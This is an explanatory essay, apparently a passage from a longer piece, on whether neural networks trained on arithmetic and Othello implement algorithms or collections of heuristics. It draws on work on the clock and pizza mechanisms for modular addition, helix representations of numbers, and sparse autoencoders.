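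The answer also depends on why someone is asking. Suppose a program has to apply one procedure to a text and then a second to the result. It could store the whole intermediate text, which is fast but takes up memory, or store none of it and rerun the first procedure each time the second needs a character, which saves memory but takes much longer. These are different algorithms to a programmer with a tiny device, but to one with plenty of time and memory, the difference is an implementation detail.

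The answer depends largely on what counts as one step. Blass and colleagues write their programs as abstract state machines, a notation that specifies how the machine's state changes at each step but not how the change is produced. In one example, a program chooses an output by looking up the answers to six yes-or-no questions from a tree of 63, where each answer determines the next question. Another program looks up all 63 answers at once and finds the output in a table with 2^63 rows, or about nine billion billion. If each program does all its work in one step, the two are equivalent in this notation, although the table version is vastly longer and involves far more work. To distinguish them, a programmer has to add a record of which questions the program used.

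With that record, the tree and the table look like different algorithms, but a series of small changes connects them. A program can look up the first k questions together in a table and then continue one question at a time. This is the tree when k is 1 and the full table when k is 63. Each increase in k looks like a change in bookkeeping. Blass found another such series in the way he alphabetizes exam papers. He divides the papers into stacks of three to five, sorts each stack by eye, and merges the stacks in pairs. With one paper per stack, this is the textbook method mergesort, and with the whole class in a single stack, it is a different one, insertion sort.

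These series pose a problem for Shore's request, because the kind of definition he wanted would sort programs into separate classes. If A is in the same class as B, and B is in the same class as C, then A must be in the same class as C. But a reasonable person could call every neighboring pair in the series the same algorithm and still call the two ends different. McDermott had used a similar series to argue that a conversational lookup table would have the same mental states as the program it came from. Blass and colleagues conclude instead that "the same algorithm" isn't a relation that sorts things into classes.

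Other proposals keep part of what Shore wanted. *Execution traces and reduction sequences* (2023) defines an algorithm as a set of execution traces, records of what happens as a program runs. Under this definition, two differently written programs that return a true-or-false input unchanged can express the same algorithm. Someone still has to decide what goes into the record, as with the 63 questions.

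Doubrovinski (2025), in *A metric on programs computing the same function*, replaces the yes-or-no question with a distance. One gets from program p to program q by a chain of transformations, each of which must leave the function unchanged whatever program it is applied to. If K(s) is the length of the shortest program that performs transformation s, the distance is

d(p, q) = the minimum, over all chains from p to q, of the largest K(s) in the chain

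Only the most complicated transformation counts, so a thousand easy changes count no more than the hardest of them. Distances can still be large, even though a programmer could paste q into an inactive part of p one character at a time, then flip a switch that activates it. A transformation that flips the switch safely in every program would have to determine whether the active and inactive parts compute the same function, and no general procedure can do that. It would need built-in information about the particular programs. Doubrovinski proves that for any function, some programs that compute it are arbitrarily far apart, and that for functions defined on infinitely many inputs, no algorithm can even roughly estimate the distance.

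However, the measure doesn't help much with the contrast between heuristics and algorithms. If a simple, general transformation can move one more question from the tree into the table, as seems likely, then the tree and the full table are close together, because the distance doesn't accumulate over the 62 changes between them. The distance reflects how hard it is to convert one program into another, which can be easy even when the two work very differently.

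### Algorithms ordered from coarse to fine

In *Mathematical Informatics*, Seiller (2026) drops the requirement that each program belong to exactly one algorithm. He defines an algorithm as a finite diagram whose points are stages of the procedure and whose arrows are labeled with operations, such as "replace x with the remainder of x divided by y". A program implements the algorithm if someone could build it by replacing each arrow with a smaller program that performs the named operation.

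Any program that implements the subtraction version of Euclid's algorithm also implements the division version, because repeated subtraction is one way to find a remainder. The reverse isn't true, since a program might find remainders by long division instead of repeated subtraction. The subtraction version refines the coarser division version by specifying how to carry out one of its steps.

Under this definition, one program implements many algorithms. The coarsest diagram for Euclid's problem has a single arrow, "find the greatest common divisor", and every correct program implements it. The finest has an arrow for each instruction in a particular correct program. Both diagrams describe that program, at different levels of detail, so neither is its only real algorithm.

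Seiller treats the type of data in the same way. Euclid's method also works on polynomials (expressions such as x² − 1). The polynomial version is a different algorithm if an operation's name refers to division of whole numbers, but the same algorithm if the name refers to any operation that satisfies certain axioms about division.

His discussion of mergesort is relevant to the idea that heuristics form an unordered bag. Mergesort splits a list in two, sorts each half, and merges the results. The general algorithm doesn't specify which half to sort first, so a program may start with either or sort both at once. Versions that fix the order are refinements of the general algorithm. An algorithm can therefore leave the order of some steps open while fixing the order of others, as mergesort does by requiring that the merging come last.

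The same approach applies to Othello-GPT. A coarse algorithm for predicting legal moves is to work out the board, test each empty square, and report the squares that pass. The test could use a list of the 15 to 18 patterns that make a move to that square legal, rather than walking along lines of pieces. A network with perfect detectors for all 1,036 patterns would follow a list of rules at the fine level and implement the three-step algorithm at the coarse level. Finding the detectors therefore can't refute the claim that the network implements the coarse algorithm, though it counts against the more specific claim that the network reuses one procedure for every line.

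The definition requires each smaller program to perform its operation correctly, so real networks fit it only approximately. Llama3-8B gets 3% of additions wrong, so strictly speaking it doesn't implement any correct addition algorithm over the range that Nikankin and colleagues tested. Seiller lists implementation up to some error as a topic for future work. He also notes that a network's complete sequence of matrix operations would count as an algorithm under his definition. To exclude this case, he asks for a description much shorter than the program.

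### What a parallel algorithm looks like from inside

Algorithms for parallel hardware, which does many things at once, can look especially like bags of rules. A commenter on the Othello study made this point with a textbook circuit, a constant-depth adder. The circuit's depth, the number of layers a signal passes through, stays the same however long the numbers are, provided each unit can read as many inputs as it needs.

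Adding quickly is difficult because the carry seems to have to travel from column to column. The circuit avoids this by testing for every possible origin of a carry at once. In binary, a carry reaches a column if both numbers have a 1 in some column to its right and every column in between has a 1 in at least one of the numbers. Adding two three-digit binary numbers requires six tests. For 5 + 3, or 101 + 011, the results are as follows.

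| Test | If it passes, carry into | 101 + 011 |
|---|---|---|
| Both have a 1 in the ones column | Twos | Passes |
| Both have a 1 in the twos column | Fours | Fails |
| Both have a 1 in the ones column and at least one has a 1 in the twos | Fours | Passes |
| Both have a 1 in the fours column | Eights | Fails |
| Both have a 1 in the twos column and at least one has a 1 in the fours | Eights | Fails |
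| Both have a 1 in the ones column and at least one has a 1 in both the twos and the fours | Eights | Passes |

In the last row, the digits in the twos and fours columns can come from different numbers. Each column then outputs 1 if an odd number of its digits, including the carry, are 1. The result is 1000 in binary, which is 8.

For ten-digit binary numbers, there are 55 such tests, and the longest passes for about 2% of pairs of numbers. The circuit is exact, and every test follows from the sentence about where carries come from. But a researcher who found these units in a network could record 55 narrow rules that fire all at once, and might well conclude that the network had no algorithm.

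The commenter also considered an ordinary program for finding legal Othello moves. Its source code might loop over the 64 squares and, for each square, over the eight directions. When the program runs, the processor performs a long series of local checks, and someone without the source code could recognize the loops only from the order of the checks. Parallel hardware could check all 512 combinations of square and direction at once. The checks would then have no order, and they would look like a mass of unrelated tests.

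This is a strong objection to inferring the absence of an algorithm from the presence of many local rules, because a parallel algorithm would also show up as many local rules. It isn't evidence that Othello-GPT or Llama3-8B contains such an algorithm. In the adder, a test never passes when there is no carry, whereas Othello-GPT's rule about A4 sometimes pushes a square toward the wrong owner and later layers have to correct it. That looks more like a heuristic, but the difference isn't decisive, because an exact algorithm can also produce wrong intermediate answers and suppress them later. For example, some fast adders compute the left half of a sum twice, once with an incoming carry and once without, and discard one result when the right half is ready.

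### How much the architecture allows

The reader who pointed out that Othello-GPT can't reuse its finished board from one move to the next also explained why this rules out a natural program for Othello. That program would have a part that computes which pieces each move flips. The part would need the current owner of each piece on the board, which depends on the flips it computed before. The transformer can't feed that part's output back into it, so any information about past moves that earlier layers use must be only partly computed. The reader suggested that in Othello-GPT, "partly computed" means probably true but not certain.

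The commenter thought of other arrangements, such as computing the top half of the board before the bottom half, but these would waste capacity whenever play was confined to one part of the board. Using one general rule for every square might not save capacity either, because the network would have to apply the rule to all the squares in the same pass, which could take as much capacity as a separate detector for each.

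In *All of Adam Karvonen's Comments + Replies*, Karvonen agreed that Othello-GPT could be close to the best its architecture permits. The simplest way to compute the board takes up to 60 sequential steps, one per move, but the network has only eight layers in which to compute the board and find the legal moves. Karvonen guessed that a network given the board as an image would learn an exact algorithm. Another commenter, gwern, suspected that Othello-GPT's wide, shallow shape was responsible and proposed training a thinner network.

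The fact that the simplest method takes sixty steps doesn't prove that every exact method needs more than eight layers. Carrying also looks like a step-by-step process, and the adder does it at a fixed depth. Whether Othello has a comparable shortcut is a separate mathematical question. But the argument does change what we can infer from the local rules. If any good solution in this architecture would consist of local rules, finding them mainly shows what transformers of this shape can do, and gives little evidence about whether training passed over a better-organized alternative.

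### Relative to a level, but not arbitrary

A description can depend on the level of analysis and still be true or false once someone has chosen the level. A train passenger's speed, for example, depends on whether one measures it against the train or the ground, but there is a right answer in each case. So even if whether we call a system a "bag of heuristics" or an "algorithm" depends on the level, it doesn't follow that these are just two ways of talking.

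Blass and colleagues, who are skeptical about a general definition, allow for this. In one of their examples, a programmer changes the names of variables, which normally makes no difference to the algorithm. But if the programmer lengthens the names until each contains the text of *War and Peace*, the compiler will eventually crash. A particular compiler may have an exact length at which it crashes, and a different compiler will have a different limit. Similarly, under Seiller's relation, once someone has fixed the diagram, the operations and the way the machine represents its data, a given program either implements the algorithm or doesn't.

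One test case is the claim that Llama3-8B does column subtraction, where the primitives are operations on decimal digits and a borrow that passes from one column to the next. In 226 − 68, the units column has to borrow because 6 is less than 8. If the model works this way, some part of its activity must represent that borrow, and erasing it should change the answer from 158 to 168. If researchers can't find such a state with a method that would detect it, they have good evidence that the model doesn't do column subtraction. Preferring a different level of description wouldn't change that result. A full lookup table has no borrow to erase, so the claim that it does column subtraction is false.

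A system can also fit an algorithm only roughly at the coarser level. In the coarse algorithm for Othello, the network computes the board and then the legal moves. Othello-GPT's internal board mostly settles around layer 5, and it is mainly the last two layers that compute the legal moves. But even very early layers contain some information about which moves are legal, and the Othello team found no sharp boundary between the phases. The two-phase description still fits the network fairly well, whereas a description in which the network updates a finished board after every move doesn't fit at all.

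Two researchers who describe a network at different levels may both be right. They disagree about the network itself only if one denies that it performs the steps the other attributes to it. Calling a network "a bag of heuristics and not an algorithm" expresses that kind of disagreement only if the researcher states which steps the missing algorithm would have had.

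## Can neurons that look like separate rules add up to one algorithm?

Neurons that look like separate rules can add up to one algorithm. The best-understood case is a small network trained on modular addition. Each neuron responds to a scattered set of inputs and favors a scattered set of answers, but together the neurons compute a single trigonometric formula.

Modular addition, the wrap-around addition in Gokhale's example, keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number, the modulus. With modulus 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112, and 70 + 60 is 17.

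In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers for modulus 113. It soon memorized those pairs, and after about 10,000 passes through them it began to get the other pairs right. When the team plotted a neuron's activation for every pair, they saw regular waves.

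### The clock

The waves suggested that the network places the numbers around a circle. In the simplest arrangement, each number sits next to the one before it. In an arrangement with frequency k, each number sits k places past the previous one, so the angle between consecutive numbers is w = 2πk/113. The network represents the number a by the point (cos wa, sin wa).

On a circle, adding numbers means adding angles. A network that has only the coordinates of the two points can do this by multiplying them:

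cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Each candidate answer c then gets the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

On a single circle, the right answer scores 1, but some wrong candidate always lies one 113th of a turn away and scores 0.998. The network used five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and added the scores. A wrong candidate that is close to the right answer on one circle is usually far from it on another. If all five circles counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong one about 2.6.

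Nanda and colleagues called this Fourier multiplication, and later researchers called it the clock algorithm. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a single-frequency formula explained over 85% of the variation in activation. Replacing those neurons' activations with the formula's values did not affect accuracy. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores clearly worsened the network's performance, and removing everything else improved it.

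### The pizza

The clock needs some part of the network to multiply. Attention can do this because how much a head copies from one position can depend on what is at another. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) removed this option by fixing the attention to weight the two numbers equally. The network still learned modular addition, this time with modulus 59.

Their explanation starts with the same circles. Averaging the two points gives their midpoint, which is

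cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The midpoint therefore lies at half the angle of the sum, or directly opposite, and the network has to double that angle. The score for candidate c becomes

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

This method needs an absolute value instead of a multiplication. The neurons in these networks apply a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Two such neurons can compute an absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The midpoints for each answer fall in a pair of opposite slices of the disc, so the team called the method the pizza algorithm.

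Its weakness is that the factor in front shrinks to zero when the two numbers lie on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, 1 and 7 have their midpoint at the center, and so do 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. Each circle is therefore a heuristic, because it helps with most pairs but can't be relied on for all of them. The network got 32.8% of sums right when Zhong and colleagues left it only one circle, and 91.4% when they left it three. Having several circles helps because numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another.

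In a network with ordinary attention, by contrast, accuracy with a single circle didn't depend on how far apart the two numbers were, and with three circles the network got every sum right. The team concluded that small changes in a network's design can lead it to learn qualitatively different algorithms for the same task.

### Three accounts of one layer

Neither team had explained how the neurons carried out the middle step. Both teams ran the layer on every possible input and checked that its outputs fitted the formula. This establishes what the layer computes, but the check is a list of cases and, as Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, doesn't compress anything.

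One of the clock researchers later guessed that the neurons were multiplying by means of squares:

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

A few ReLU neurons can approximate the squaring function with straight segments, so each neuron would have supplied a piece of the curve.

Yip and colleagues found a different answer in networks with fixed attention. Most neurons have one main frequency and a phase φ, which determines where on the circle the neuron responds most. The pattern that the neuron adds to the scores has almost exactly twice that phase. With many neurons at evenly spread phases, their sum approximates an integral:

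∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] × cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(w(a + b − c)), with φ running from −π to π

An integral is the area under a curve, usually estimated by adding up the areas of thin rectangles. Here each neuron supplies one rectangle. The right-hand side is the clock's score. The factor that depends on a − b multiplies every rectangle equally, so it does not appear in the integral.

For example, suppose five neurons have centers spaced evenly around a 12-hour clock face, at 12, 2.4, 4.8, 7.2 and 9.6 o'clock. Each neuron fires when the midpoint of the two inputs is less than three hours from its center, and it promotes answers around twice its center. This is a sensible rule of thumb because the sum of two inputs is twice their midpoint. For 8 + 6, the midpoint is 7, the right answer is 2, and three of the neurons fire.

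| Neuron's center | Favors answers around | Adds to 1 | Adds to 2 | Adds to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.2 | 2.4 | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| 4.8 | 9.6 | −0.08 | −0.27 | −0.39 |
| 9.6 | 7.2 | −0.21 | −0.19 | −0.12 |
| Total | | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.44 |

No neuron peaks at 2, yet 2 gets the highest total of the twelve hours. The five neurons together give the right answer for 132 of the 144 possible sums. In the other 12, the inputs are exactly six hours apart and no neuron fires.

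The trained network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely had 512 neurons and four main frequencies, and its sums came within 3 to 5% of the integrals. The team trained 150 more networks. In 100 of the 151, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input as in its output, and for 82% of the frequencies in those networks the error was below 10%. From the weights alone, the team could also guarantee a loose upper bound on the main network's error, between 48 and 70% depending on the frequency, which a list of cases couldn't have provided.

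The final scores of this supposed pizza network fitted the clock formula better than the pizza formula because most neurons also carried a second, weaker wave at twice the main frequency. This wave helps most when the two numbers are nearly opposite, which is where the pizza method is weak.

### Noisy rules with a proof

He, Wang and colleagues proved in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) that a sum of such neurons can give the right answer every time. They trained a network of 512 neurons, without attention, on addition modulo 23. Each neuron's contribution contains a wave that peaks at the correct answer, plus noise that depends on the neuron's phase. They describe the result as majority voting.

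The proof has conditions. Every frequency must have the same number of neurons, the neurons must have equal strength, and the phases within each frequency must balance around the circle. Most of the noise then cancels. For inputs x and y and modulus p, the score of each candidate is proportional to

−1 + p/2 (if the candidate is x + y) + p/4 (if it is 2x) + p/4 (if it is 2y)

For 3 + 5 modulo 23, the correct answer, 8, scores 10.5. The wrong answers 6 and 10 each score 4.75, and every other candidate scores −1. The proof assumes neurons that square their input, whereas the trained network used ReLU. But when the researchers replaced ReLU with squaring in the trained network, it still got every sum right.

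Exact balance isn't essential. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that, for ReLU neurons with random phases, the chance of a correct answer approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows.

These networks closely fit the definition of a bag of heuristics. Each neuron is an unreliable rule, the neurons' contributions can be added in any order, and the network outputs the answer with the highest total. The bag is also an algorithm because of how the rules are related. They all follow one formula, differing only in frequency and phase, and the spread of the phases makes their errors cancel. Nobody could discover this by labeling the neurons one at a time, because the spread is a property of the whole set.

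Memana (2026) showed in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* that a neuron trained on the task by itself need not settle on a single frequency. The results of He and colleagues concern networks with many neurons.

### Twenty rules for 91 answers

Narrow rules can also form an algorithm without trigonometry. The Chinese Remainder Theorem applies to moduli that are products of numbers with no common factor, such as 91 = 7 × 13. It implies that the remainders after division by 7 and by 13 determine any number from 0 to 90.

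Suppose a network that adds modulo 91 has seven detectors, one for each remainder the sum can leave when divided by 7, and thirteen more for the remainders when divided by 13. Each detector that matches the sum gives one point to every answer from 0 to 90 with the same remainder. For 58 + 43, the sum is 101, so the correct answer is 10. Dividing 101 by 7 leaves 3, so one detector gives a point to 3, 10, 17 and so on up to 87, which makes 13 answers. Dividing 101 by 13 leaves 10, so another detector gives a point to 10, 23, 36, 49, 62, 75 and 88. Only 10 gets two points, while 18 other answers get one and the remaining 72 get none.

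The same 20 rules handle all 8,281 pairs of inputs without error. A researcher who found them in a network could accurately describe them as 20 separate heuristics, each narrowing the answer to 7 or 13 candidates. Together they also carry out a known algorithm, which splits a problem into two smaller ones and combines the results.

We can compare them with two rules from the toy example for 226 − 68, one for results from 150 to 180 and one for results that end in 8. The pair is only an illustration, since nobody has found that Llama3-8B relies on these two alone. Without the example's third rule, the correct answer, 158, ties with 168 and 178. Ranges of ten consecutive numbers would break the tie, because each contains only one number that ends in 8.

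The two kinds of rules would still differ in the information they need about the inputs. The remainder of a sum after division by 7 depends only on the remainders of the two inputs, so the seven detectors need only those remainders. But knowing the range of each input doesn't narrow down their difference as much. If one number is between 220 and 229 and the other between 60 and 69, their difference could be anything from 151 to 169. A rule for a narrow range of results therefore needs more precise information about the inputs, and part of the subtraction has to happen before the rule can apply.

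### Approximate cosets

Most of the networks in these studies had a prime modulus, such as 59 or 113. A prime has no factors except 1 and itself, so the theorem offers no way to split the problem. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that networks use an approximate version of the method anyway.

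Numbers that share a remainder, such as 3, 10, 17 and so on, form a coset. The team had expected networks to learn the exact theorem whenever the modulus had suitable factors. With modulus 66, the networks favored frequencies that divide 66, which correspond to exact cosets. But they often learned only one such frequency, along with others that don't divide 66, and the neurons for both kinds looked alike.

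The neurons that didn't fit respond to what the team calls approximate cosets. With modulus 59 and frequency 17, adding 7 to a number moves it 119 places round the circle, which is two full turns plus one place. So a wave of this frequency centered on 10 is almost as strong at 3 and 17, slightly weaker at 24, and positive for 29 of the 59 numbers. The exact detector for remainder 3 responds equally to 3, 10, 17 and 24, whereas this wave fades gradually.

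Fuzzier detectors can still single out one answer if there are enough frequencies. McCracken and colleagues model the scores as a sum of m waves with randomly chosen frequencies. With modulus n, the right answer leads every other by more than a fraction δ of its own score, with probability at least ρ, if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

A lead of one tenth with 90% probability requires six frequencies for a modulus of 113 and only 13 for a modulus of a million. The number of frequencies required grows with the logarithm of the modulus n, as does the largest number of factors the exact theorem could use. In experiments with many moduli, the number of frequencies that networks learned also grew roughly logarithmically, except that networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable representation of the inputs learned about n/2.

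The proposed algorithm is a template. A network uses on the order of log n frequencies, and for each one it has neurons whose phases pick out different approximate cosets that contain the answer. The template doesn't specify how the network computes the waves, so the clock and the pizza both fit it. The team compares this to a standard graph search method, which remains the same method whichever data structure stores the list of nodes to visit.

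### Are the clock and the pizza one algorithm?

The approximate-coset template is so broad that it may hide differences that matter. An approximate coset can be almost any size, up to the full set of numbers. Any neuron that follows a single wave is positive on one stretch of its circle, so it automatically fires on an approximate coset. The evidence comes instead from the findings that the neurons follow waves and that a few frequencies are enough. Those findings could have turned out otherwise, and they rule out a lookup table, but they don't show that two networks compute their waves in the same way.

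A pizza network with only one circle fails on pairs of opposite numbers, while a clock network with one circle doesn't. To predict the errors of a damaged or heavily trimmed network, an engineer would need to know which kind it was, and the template doesn't distinguish them.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, some of the same researchers (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) make the stronger claim that the clock, as originally described, hardly ever arises in practice. They took a trained clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published and looked at all the neurons of one frequency together. If the network's attention had already added the angles, the input pairs would have formed a circle. Instead, the pairs filled a disc, as in a pizza network, and two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variation. The researchers found similar patterns across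 hundreds of newly trained networks.

If that is right, the clock formula still describes the scores well, but the first layer doesn't produce them in the way people had assumed. However, the paper's own statistics show differences between the two designs. The distributions of where neurons respond most are close but significantly different. On one of the measures Zhong and colleagues devised to tell clocks from pizzas, the difference is listed as very strong in the appendix, although the measure can't classify every network. Networks with ordinary attention also contain a few neurons that respond directly to the sum, which the other design lacks. The phrase "nearly the same", from one of the paper's headings, is fairer than the abstract's claim that both implement the same algorithm.

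Work from 2026 hasn't settled the matter. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a study of modular multiplication, credits the clock and pizza research with showing that several algorithms exist for one task. It also credits the 2025 work with unifying all known addition algorithms. Both can be true, since one program can implement a coarse algorithm and a finer one at the same time.

### From small networks to language models

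People designed the constant-depth adder to carry out an algorithm with many narrow rules. Networks trained on modular addition can learn to do the same, so finding thousands of narrow rules in a language model doesn't show that the model lacks an algorithm.

This doesn't show that the heuristics in Llama3-8B also form an algorithm. The small networks learned a single task, usually under a penalty on large weights, which favors simpler solutions. In the experiments of Nanda and colleagues, networks didn't go from memorizing sums to adding in general without that penalty or something similar. Llama3-8B learned arithmetic as a small part of predicting text, and it still gets some sums wrong.

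The evidence also differs in kind. For modular addition, researchers have an equation that predicts how strongly each neuron will fire on each input, and the network works just as well when they replace most of its neurons with the predictions. For Llama3-8B, Nikankin and colleagues had labels such as "result from 150 to 180", which describe where a neuron tends to be active. A comparable case for an algorithm would need a rule that generates these labels, much as a frequency and a phase generate the neurons in the modular addition network. The model would also have to keep doing arithmetic when the rule's predictions replace the neurons. Studies of addition in large language models have looked for related patterns.

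Researchers have not yet found such a rule, but that is weak evidence that none exists. The clock paper appeared in January 2023, and the explanation of the neurons as terms of an integral followed in December 2024. It took nearly two years to explain one layer of a network with a few thousand possible inputs, even though researchers already knew what that layer computed.

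## Does the verdict depend on the units the researcher picks?

The verdict often depends on the units, because the same layer of a network can look like a short program, a set of rules or a list of memorized examples. One interpretability researcher illustrates this with an imaginary model that names the type of object in pictures of red eggs, red cubes, blue eggs and blue cubes. One layer represents the object's color and shape, and the next layer uses both to choose a word. The earlier layer also contains traces of less important details, such as whether the surface is furry. Suppose researchers study this earlier layer with twenty pictures.

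A researcher could describe the layer's activity on the twenty pictures with two features, redness and cubeness, much as a programmer would describe a program with two variables. They could also use four features, one for each type of object, and get a list of four rules. With twenty features, one per picture, they would have a lookup table. All three descriptions fit the activity.

The researcher who proposed the example places these descriptions on a spectrum that runs from memorized inputs, through cases that group similar inputs, to the primitive operations of the computation. Cases help someone looking for errors, who can test four kinds of object instead of every possible picture. Memorized items may even be the right units for facts such as celebrities' birth dates, which no rule would generate. But the choice of units affects what a description predicts about new inputs. The four-object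 description predicts nothing about a green cube, while the two-property description at least predicts that the layer will register a cube.

### How a sparse autoencoder picks features

Researchers often leave the choice of features to a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activity from a large set of features while using only a few at a time. A common version minimizes

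|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m)

Here x is the activity, x̂ is the rebuilt version, and fᵢ is the non-negative strength of feature i. The number λ sets how heavily training penalizes active features, and m is the autoencoder's width, the number of features available.

The four objects can be drawn as the corners of a square, with red at +1 and blue at −1 on one axis, and cube at +1 and egg at −1 on the other. An autoencoder with two features can start from the blue egg and add 2 units of redness, 2 units of cubeness, or both. If the four objects are equally common, the average penalty is 2λ. An autoencoder with four features can start from the center and have one feature pointing to each corner. Each corner is √2 units away, so the penalty falls to about 1.41λ. Both autoencoders reconstruct the four objects perfectly, but training favors the second, even if the network's next layer uses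 color and shape separately.

With twenty features, the autoencoder can give each picture its own feature and also reconstruct the furry surfaces. As an autoencoder gets wider, its features may therefore go from representing properties to objects to single pictures, even though the network it describes stays the same.

### Three readings of addition

Something similar has happened with real language models. Nikankin and colleagues found a bag of heuristics in four models, including GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. A few months later, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied those two models and Llama3.1-8B in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They concluded that all three use the clock algorithm, the method of adding angles that researchers had found in small networks trained on modular addition.

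GPT-J correctly answered 80.5% of all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%. The prompts included short instructions, which worked better than bare sums.

Their starting point was how the models represent a single number. They ran GPT-J on the numbers from 0 to 360 and split the resulting activity into waves. Strong waves repeated every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, and for numbers below 100 there was also a component that grew steadily. The researchers added a wave that repeats every 100 numbers, partly because people write numbers in base ten. Their model of the number a combines nine quantities:

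a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each pair of waves places the number on a circle. For instance, 17 is at position 1 on the circle of 2, position 2 on the circle of 5, position 7 on the circle of 10 and position 17 on the circle of 100. A circle combined with a straight line makes a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole arrangement a generalized helix.

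To check that GPT-J uses this structure, they gave it a sum with the wrong first number, then patched in the activity that the helix formula predicts for the right one. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the right answer by 7.21 on average, while patching in the model's real activity for the right number raised it by 8.34. Using nine directions chosen by a standard statistical method raised the logit by 6.13, and using a polynomial formula raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order had no causal effect, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit anything. But on three of five other tasks, including integer division, the helix did worse than the statistical method, which suggests that the models also represent numbers in other ways.

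In GPT-J, attention heads (mostly in layers 9 to 14) copy the two helices to the last position. The MLP layers from 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and those from 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. About 1% of the neurons (4,587) were enough to complete 80% of the prompts. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted each neuron's input with waves in a, b and a + b. When they replaced the real inputs with the fitted ones, the model kept roughly 75% of the performance it had with the same neurons' real inputs.

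This is closer than labels are to the evidence from modular addition, where a formula could replace most of the neurons. But the formula here is much looser, with 27 adjustable numbers for each neuron. It also includes a + b, so it can describe neurons that use the sum but can't explain how the model calculates it. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge they could not isolate the step that combines the two helices. They also say that the clock may be one method in an ensemble, and that the helix for the sum matters less in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models.

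Anthropic researchers gave a third description in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku using features learned by a component that imitates the model's MLP layers and, like a sparse autoencoder, activates only a few features at a time. For 36 + 59, they found two paths. The first estimates that the answer is around 92. The second has a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5. Together, the two paths lead to 95. The features on the second path resemble entries in a memorized addition table.

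| Study | Units | Models | Reported fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues | Single neurons | Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | 91% of the top neurons in Llama3-8B match a rule type |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | Waves that form a helix | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3.1-8B | Fitted waves keep about 75% of the top neurons' performance in GPT-J |
| *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* | Learned features | Claude 3.5 Haiku | No comparable percentage |

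The first percentage counts neurons and the second measures performance, so the higher number in the first row doesn't make the bag of heuristics the better explanation. Anthropic says its method helps explain "a part of what happens" when Claude responds.

### Where the readings agree and conflict

The three descriptions differ largely in how they divide up the same information. A rule such as "result from 150 to 180" concerns the rough size of the answer, which the helix represents with its straight line and its largest circle. A rule about the remainder after division by 5 picks out one position on the circle of 5, and a rule about the last digit picks out one on the circle of 10. Claude's two paths also separate rough size from last digit.

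Nikankin and colleagues chose the rule types in the first description "through manual observation", looking for patterns that a person could recognize. Their matching procedure can also label a wave as a rule. Suppose a neuron's contribution follows a perfect wave that repeats every five numbers and peaks when the result leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. Its strength is 1 at the peak, 0.31 for remainders of 1 and 3, and −0.81 for remainders of 0 and 4. The prompts where it contributes most all have a remainder of 2, so the neuron would match the remainder rule perfectly, and the label would leave out the rest of the wave.

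Kantamneni and Tegmark also chose their waves, and they were looking for a helix when they fitted one. These choices don't make either team's results false, since both teams changed the parts they had described and checked the effect on the model's answers. But in the same set of neurons, most can match a rule and most can also match a wave.

*A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a study of Llama 3.1 8B by the interpretability company Goodfire, gives further evidence that the descriptions overlap. It describes an addition module in layer 18 that solves a small modular sum on each of several circles, where each circle represents numbers modulo a different value. For 6 + 8, the answers are 0 modulo 2, 4 modulo 5 and 4 modulo 10, which all fit 14. The neurons fall into groups according to the circle they read from and write to. To find the month six months after August, the model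 uses the same module to add 8 and 6, then converts 14 to February.

If this account is right, the neurons belong to a few groups that do the same kind of sum with different moduli, rather than being unrelated rules, and the model reuses these groups for numbers, days and months. The researchers tested the module by changing positions on the circles and checking which month the model named. They had to make the circles many times stronger than normal to get the effect, and they describe their causal account as incomplete.

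There is still a real disagreement about how the model works out the last digit. A model could store a table of results for the 100 pairs of final digits, or it could use one method for every pair, adding angles on the circle of 10. Anthropic's features look like a stored table, and the clock looks like angle addition. However, the penalty on active features could lead a trained component to split a single rotation into separate cases, as it splits color and shape into four objects, so table-like features are weak evidence of a stored table. A good helix fit for the answer is also weak evidence of rotation, because a model could look up the last digit in a table and still write the result onto a circle.

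### Causal abstraction

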